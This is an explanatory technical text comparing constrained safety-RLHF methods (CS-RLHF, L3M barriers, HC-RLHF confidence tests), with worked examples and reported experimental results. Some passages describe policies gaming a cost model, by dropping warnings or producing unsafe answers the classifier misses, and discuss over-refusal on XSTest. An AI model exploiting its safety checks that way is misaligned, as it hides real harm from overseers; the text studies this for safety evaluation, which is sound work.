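Tail limits replace the average cost with a stricter measure, while other methods keep the average and change how training enforces the limit. CS-RLHF uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. L3M uses a barrier that pushes the policy back before it reaches the limit. HC-RLHF sets its training target below the limit, then tests the finished model on new prompts. Of these three methods, only the fixed penalty leaves the best policy exactly at a binding limit.

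### A fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* introduces CS-RLHF, which keeps λ constant and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big).$$

The penalty is zero for a policy below the limit, so making the policy safer doesn't reduce it further. The penalty depends only on the average across answers, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. RePO prevents this by penalizing each unsafe answer.

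In the two-answer example with β = 1 and a limit of 0, the objective at $p = 1/4$ rises by about 0.775 for each extra point of expected cost. If the penalty weight λ is above 0.775, the penalty outweighs that gain and the best policy stays at $p = 1/4$. An ordinary fixed weight, which also rewards the model for lowering its cost below the limit, gives a very different result.

| λ | Expected cost with an ordinary fixed weight | Expected cost with a penalty only above the limit |
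|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0 |

The argument works for any such problem that has a best multiplier $\lambda^\star$. If a policy's expected cost is $e$ above the limit, its objective is at most $\lambda^\star e$ higher than the best permitted policy's, because $\lambda^\star$ is the rate at which the objective improves as the limit loosens, and that rate never increases. The penalty subtracts $\lambda e$, so if $\lambda$ is above $\lambda^\star$, every policy that breaks the limit scores worse than the best permitted one.

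A developer therefore only needs to set the weight λ high enough, and λ can't oscillate because it is fixed. But the best policy is the same one that a perfectly tuned multiplier would find, and it still gives the full answer a quarter of the time. Without a KL penalty, an ordinary weight can't make $p = 1/4$ the unique best policy, but a fixed penalty on cost above the limit does so for any λ above 0.5.

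The paper's own theorem promises less. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The theorem holds because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty of more than $R_{\max}$, so its total score would be below zero. A permitted policy incurs no penalty and would score higher, as long as its reward is at least zero. Learned rewards are often negative, and if they can go as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument needs twice the weight. In the two-answer example $R_{\max}$ is 3, so the theorem gives a weight of 30 to keep the violation to 0.1, although any weight above 0.775 prevents violations entirely.

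A very large weight has a drawback in training, because the measured average is noisy and the penalty switches fully on or off with it. Suppose the example's policy learns in small steps from batches of 64 answers. With a weight of 30, the penalty cancels the pull of the reward by switching on in only about one update in 50, so the policy settles roughly 0.35 below the limit. With a weight of 1, it settles about 0.14 above it. The weight therefore affects the outcome, even though in theory any weight above 0.775 should be enough.

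### Penalty weights and human comparisons

The CS-RLHF paper compares a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. Its cost runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the safety threshold. With the lower weights, the cost fell below the threshold for nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. With a weight of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many had low helpfulness scores.

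These results don't contradict the theory. Rescaling the costs in the two-answer example to the range 0 to 1 would raise the critical weight from 0.775 to about 3.1, so a real model's critical weight could well lie between 3 and 30. But if 0.5 was also the limit on the average, a model whose answers all scored below 0.5 finished below that limit. The noise effect or a shortage of answers scoring just under the threshold could explain this. The team chose the weight by trying several values, so the fixed penalty still needs tuning even though it removes the learning rate for λ.

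Human evaluators then compared CS-RLHF's answers with those of three other models on 1,172 prompts.

| Compared with | Helpfulness: wins / losses / ties | Harmlessness: wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 602 / 503 / 67 | 677 / 455 / 40 |
| SACPO | 695 / 461 / 16 | 554 / 509 / 109 |
| P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO | 432 / 258 / 482 | 127 / 97 / 948 |

According to the paper's abstract, CS-RLHF was preferred about 60% of the time for both harmlessness and helpfulness. Against Safe RLHF, its win rate was 59% for harmlessness but only 54% for helpfulness, counting a tie as half a win.

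CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, so the team trained four models to separate the cost model's effect from that of the penalty. Human evaluators judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
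| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone added 6 percentage points of safe answers and the new cost model alone added 11, but together they added almost 30, possibly because the two cost models use different scales and settings that suit one may work poorly with the other. The gains may be smaller on other prompts, since these came from the team's own collection, which resembles the data behind the new cost model.

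### Does Safe RLHF's cost model misjudge safe answers?

The team trained the new cost model as a classifier on 2,500 prompt–response pairs labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. They dropped rankings because they think comparisons can overwhelm the labels. If annotators rank one harmless answer as slightly worse than another, the ranking loss pushes the lower-ranked answer's cost up, perhaps past zero.

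Their counterexample has a very safe answer with a cost fixed at −0.9 and a second answer that is also safe but slightly less so. With $K$ answers there are $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs but only $K$ labels. They assume that every pair ranks the second answer as the more harmful one, which gives it the loss

$$-\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\log\sigma(C_2 + 0.9) \;-\; K\log\sigma(-C_2),$$

where $C_2$ is its cost. With five answers there are ten comparisons and five labels, and the loss is lowest when $C_2$ is about 0.1. The cost model would then call a safe answer unsafe.

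The counterexample's arithmetic is right, but its set-up doesn't match Safe RLHF. In a set of five, an answer appears in four pairs, not ten. More importantly, Safe RLHF's loss includes a label term for each answer in every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the best $C_2$ is exactly half the safer answer's cost, or −0.45, and it stays negative however many answers there are. The counterexample raises a valid concern about losses that count each label once, but it doesn't show a flaw in Safe RLHF's loss.

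The evidence on keywords is more direct. One answer to a question about how a character in a book could pick a lock advised calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80 on a scale where anything above 0.5 is unsafe, while the new model scored it 0.05. An answer that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to try it scored 0.70 with Safe RLHF's model and 0.35 with the new one. If such words raise a cost model's score, training can lower the cost by removing warnings.

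The team also used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Of the Safe RLHF model's answers to the harmless prompts, the old cost model accepted 18, the new one accepted 225 and human evaluators accepted 221. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own data, the old cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with other results. Dai and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 85% to 96% on safety labels, whereas these counts imply 58%. In the RePO experiments, the first-round Beaver cost model classified over 90% of Beaver-v1's answers as safe, which would be impossible if it flagged nine in ten safe answers on those prompts. A threshold set too low would catch every unsafe answer and flag most safe ones, as the CS-RLHF team found. The keyword examples may still point to a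 real weakness, but its size is uncertain.

### Barriers that keep the policy below the limit

A fixed penalty has no effect until the policy crosses the limit. A logarithmic barrier acts earlier by adding a term to the objective that falls without bound as the limit approaches:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \mu\,\ln\big(d - \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\big).$$

The number μ sets the barrier's strength. In the two-answer example with a limit of 0 and no KL penalty, the objective is $1 + 2p + \mu\ln(1 - 4p)$. It peaks where the gain from reward equals the push from the barrier:

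$$2 = \frac{4\mu}{1-4p}, \qquad \text{so the slack is} \quad 1 - 4p = 2\mu.$$

With μ at 0.1, the policy stops 0.2 below the limit and gives the full answer 20% of the time. With μ at 0.01, this slack is 0.02. The slack equals 2μ for μ below 0.5, and above that the policy never gives the full answer. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the slack at μ = 0.1 is about 0.12.

A barrier acts like a multiplier equal to μ divided by the slack. In the example this is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, the weight at which reward and cost balance without a KL penalty. The weight changes as soon as the measured slack does, so training doesn't have to learn it from past violations. The drawback is that the policy never quite reaches the limit.

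A smaller μ leaves less slack but makes the push more abrupt. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes this trade-off in Interior-point Policy Optimization, an earlier barrier method. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the measured slack changes the penalty weight by about 5% when μ is 0.1, but can double it when μ is 0.01.

*L3Ms* (Lagrange Large Language Models; Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) handles this by starting with a large μ and shrinking it during training. It also replaces the logarithm with a straight line once the slack falls below μ². The logarithm is undefined above the limit, but the line lets training recover from a violation. With a single limit, the line's slope is 1/μ, so the penalty on a policy over the limit gets heavier as μ shrinks.

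### Where barrier-trained models ended up

Dhillon and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to imitate good answers from a dataset of conversations, with limits on the average properties of the model's own answers. They used no KL penalty. In one experiment they set a minimum and a maximum average length. Without limits, the average was 121.6 tokens.

| Permitted average length | Result | Middle of the range |
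|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 100–150 | 120.7 | 125 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 112.5 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 137.5 |
| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 81.25 |
| 87.5–100 | 92.7 | 93.75 |
| 100–112.5 | 104.8 | 106.25 |
| 112.5–125 | 117.3 | 118.75 |

All ten models stayed within their limits, and seven finished within two tokens of the middle of their range. If training had found the best permitted policy, we would expect most to finish at the end of their range nearest 121.6. The model with a range of 100 to 125 could have kept its natural length, but its answers were ten tokens shorter.

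Length had almost no effect on how well these models imitated the data. The prediction error, which the paper calls perplexity, stayed between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 without limits. Because the objective pulled so weakly, the two barriers mostly pushed against each other and balanced in the middle. The objective usually pulls strongly against a harmlessness limit, so slack this large is less likely there.

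In a second experiment, the team set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared L3M with models that learned their multipliers. The learned-multiplier models exceeded the required scores by more than necessary and had prediction errors of at least 0.822, compared with 0.804 to 0.820 for L3M. At the three pairs of limits where the published table gives both results, the errors differed by only 0.004 to 0.008. The researchers attribute the difference to L3M's better multipliers and describe learned ones as extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Although L3M has built-in slack, it seems to have left less slack than the learned-multiplier models in this test, probably because the learned multipliers were too high.

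A shrinking barrier still doesn't keep every intermediate model within the limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method learns by slightly perturbing the model and asking people to compare the results, so any unsafe intermediate model would answer real prompts. It starts from a model known to be safe, uses a cautious estimate of the slack, and never takes a step that could use up more than half of it.

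They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with only eight trainable numbers and simulated human judgements from the Beaver reward and cost models.

| | Barrier method | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate models that broke the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest slack | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

Some of the multiplier method's extra helpfulness came from breaking the limit. Its intermediate models that met the limit averaged 2.86, so a gap of 0.12 remains, about a quarter of their improvement over the starting model. The safety record is impressive, but the settings that Chen and colleagues list imply that it took about 157 million simulated feedback judgements per run, far more than people could supply.

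### Why a test on new answers needs a margin

A developer normally checks a finished model on a fresh sample of prompts. If the sample has 1,000 answers and the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the measured average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$. For a policy exactly at the limit, the measured average will be above the limit about half the time, even though the policy meets it. To measure below the limit in 95% of tests, the policy needs a true slack of $1.645 \times 0.32 \approx 0.52$.

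A stricter test guards against the opposite mistake, in which an unsafe model passes by luck. It requires the measured average to be at least 0.52 below the limit.

| True slack | Chance that the measured average is below the limit | Chance of passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.52 | 95% | 50% |
| 1.04 | 99.9% | 95% |

Training that aims for the limit therefore prepares a model poorly for the stricter test. To be likely to pass, a model needs about twice the margin that the test requires. More data also helps, since using 4,000 answers halves every slack figure in the table.

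HC-RLHF combines a stricter test of this kind with training that aims below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set part of the data aside before training. The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a candidate with a multiplier, but under a pessimistic limit on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
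2. Generate answers to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
3. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

If the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the sample average is roughly normally distributed, the chance of returning a model over the limit is at most δ, which the researchers set to 10%. This guarantee covers only one test. A candidate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, but if a developer tested five such candidates, each on new data, the chance that at least one would pass is about 23%.

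The pessimistic limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] + K\,\mathrm{SD}(c) \le d, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $B$ is the training batch size, $n$ is the number of test answers, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are both about 1.28 or 1.29 for a δ of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues chose the 4 and the 2 by experiment. They inflated the margin because training checks many versions of a model on the same data, which makes the measured costs look too good.

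If $B$ counts all 128 answers that the four processors handle at once, then $K$ is about 0.5 with 4,000 test answers. With a standard deviation of 10, the average cost would then have to be 5 points below the limit, although the test itself requires a margin of only 0.2 points. In the two-answer example, a $K$ of 0.5 lowers the best $p$ from 25% to 10%. The expected cost is then −0.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so the policy is still exactly at a limit, but it is now the safer, pessimistic limit that the developer set.

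In the main experiment, the researchers ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a limit of 0. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised 10%. Because the safety test never rejected a model, the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but provides little evidence about how well the test works.

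On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met the stricter limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run, so Safe RLHF's two failures could be chance. Still, a method that aims exactly at the limit can be expected to miss it fairly often.

### What slack costs and what it buys

A margin that covers only sampling error can lower the reward very little. In the two-answer example, the costs at the limit have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a test on 1,000 answers needs a margin of 0.09. That margin lowers the share of full answers from 25% to about 23% and the expected reward by 0.045. HC-RLHF's margin of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.3. If the careful answer is a refusal, refusals rise from 75% to 77% with the smaller margin and to 90% with the larger one.

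Results on real models are mixed. Chittepu and colleagues found with LARA that raising λ beyond what the limit required mainly reduced helpfulness, but HC-RLHF's larger margin came with no visible loss. A GPT judge compared Llama-3.2-3B models trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. However, HC-RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may have improved both scores and hidden any loss from the margin.

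A model can become more cautious without refusing more harmless requests. On XSTest, human evaluators accepted 225 of CS-RLHF's answers to 250 harmless prompts, compared with 221 of Safe RLHF's. They also accepted 191 of CS-RLHF's answers to 200 harmful prompts, compared with 179 of Safe RLHF's. A better cost model can improve both results because it lets training remove harmful answers without penalising safe ones.

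A developer can usually reduce the margin needed for sampling error by running a larger test instead of giving up helpfulness. Any margin beyond that makes sense as protection against changes in the prompts. The average cost of Zhang and colleagues' reference model differed by 0.76 points between two prompt sets, more than the 0.52 points needed to cover sampling error with 1,000 answers.

### Errors that no margin on the score can rule out

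All these margins apply to the cost model's score, and a larger test only measures that score more precisely. Suppose a language model's measured average is −0.6, but the cost model underestimates the harm in the answers by 1 point on average. The true average is then 0.4, above the limit of 0, yet the language model would pass a test of a million answers with high statistical confidence.

In HC-RLHF, the cost model's zero point adds to this problem. The researchers trained the model only on rankings, which leave the zero point arbitrary. The safety test therefore certifies that the average cost is below a certain number, but nothing in the training makes that number match what people consider safe.

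CS-RLHF's classifier has a meaningful threshold, but it still makes errors. It classified 898 of 1,000 answers from the trained model as safe, and human evaluators judged 56 of those unsafe, or about 6%. On the 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's data, only 8 of the 452 answers it classified as safe were labelled unsafe, or about 2%. The prompts differed, so training may not be the cause of the higher error rate, but a policy that learns to score well on a classifier will tend to produce the unsafe answers that the classifier misses.

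Such errors matter most near a limit. Suppose the limit allowed at most 12% unsafe answers. The classifier flagged 10.2% of the trained model's answers, with a 95% upper bound of 11.8%, so the model would pass even with a margin for sampling error. But the classifier also missed 56 unsafe answers, or 5.6% of the total. If people agreed with at least 65 of its 102 flags, the true share of unsafe answers would be above 12%.

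A developer needs human labels on the finished model's answers, including those the cost model classifies as safe, to cover this kind of error. A precise estimate requires many labels. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers and find none unsafe, the true share could still be as high as 1%.
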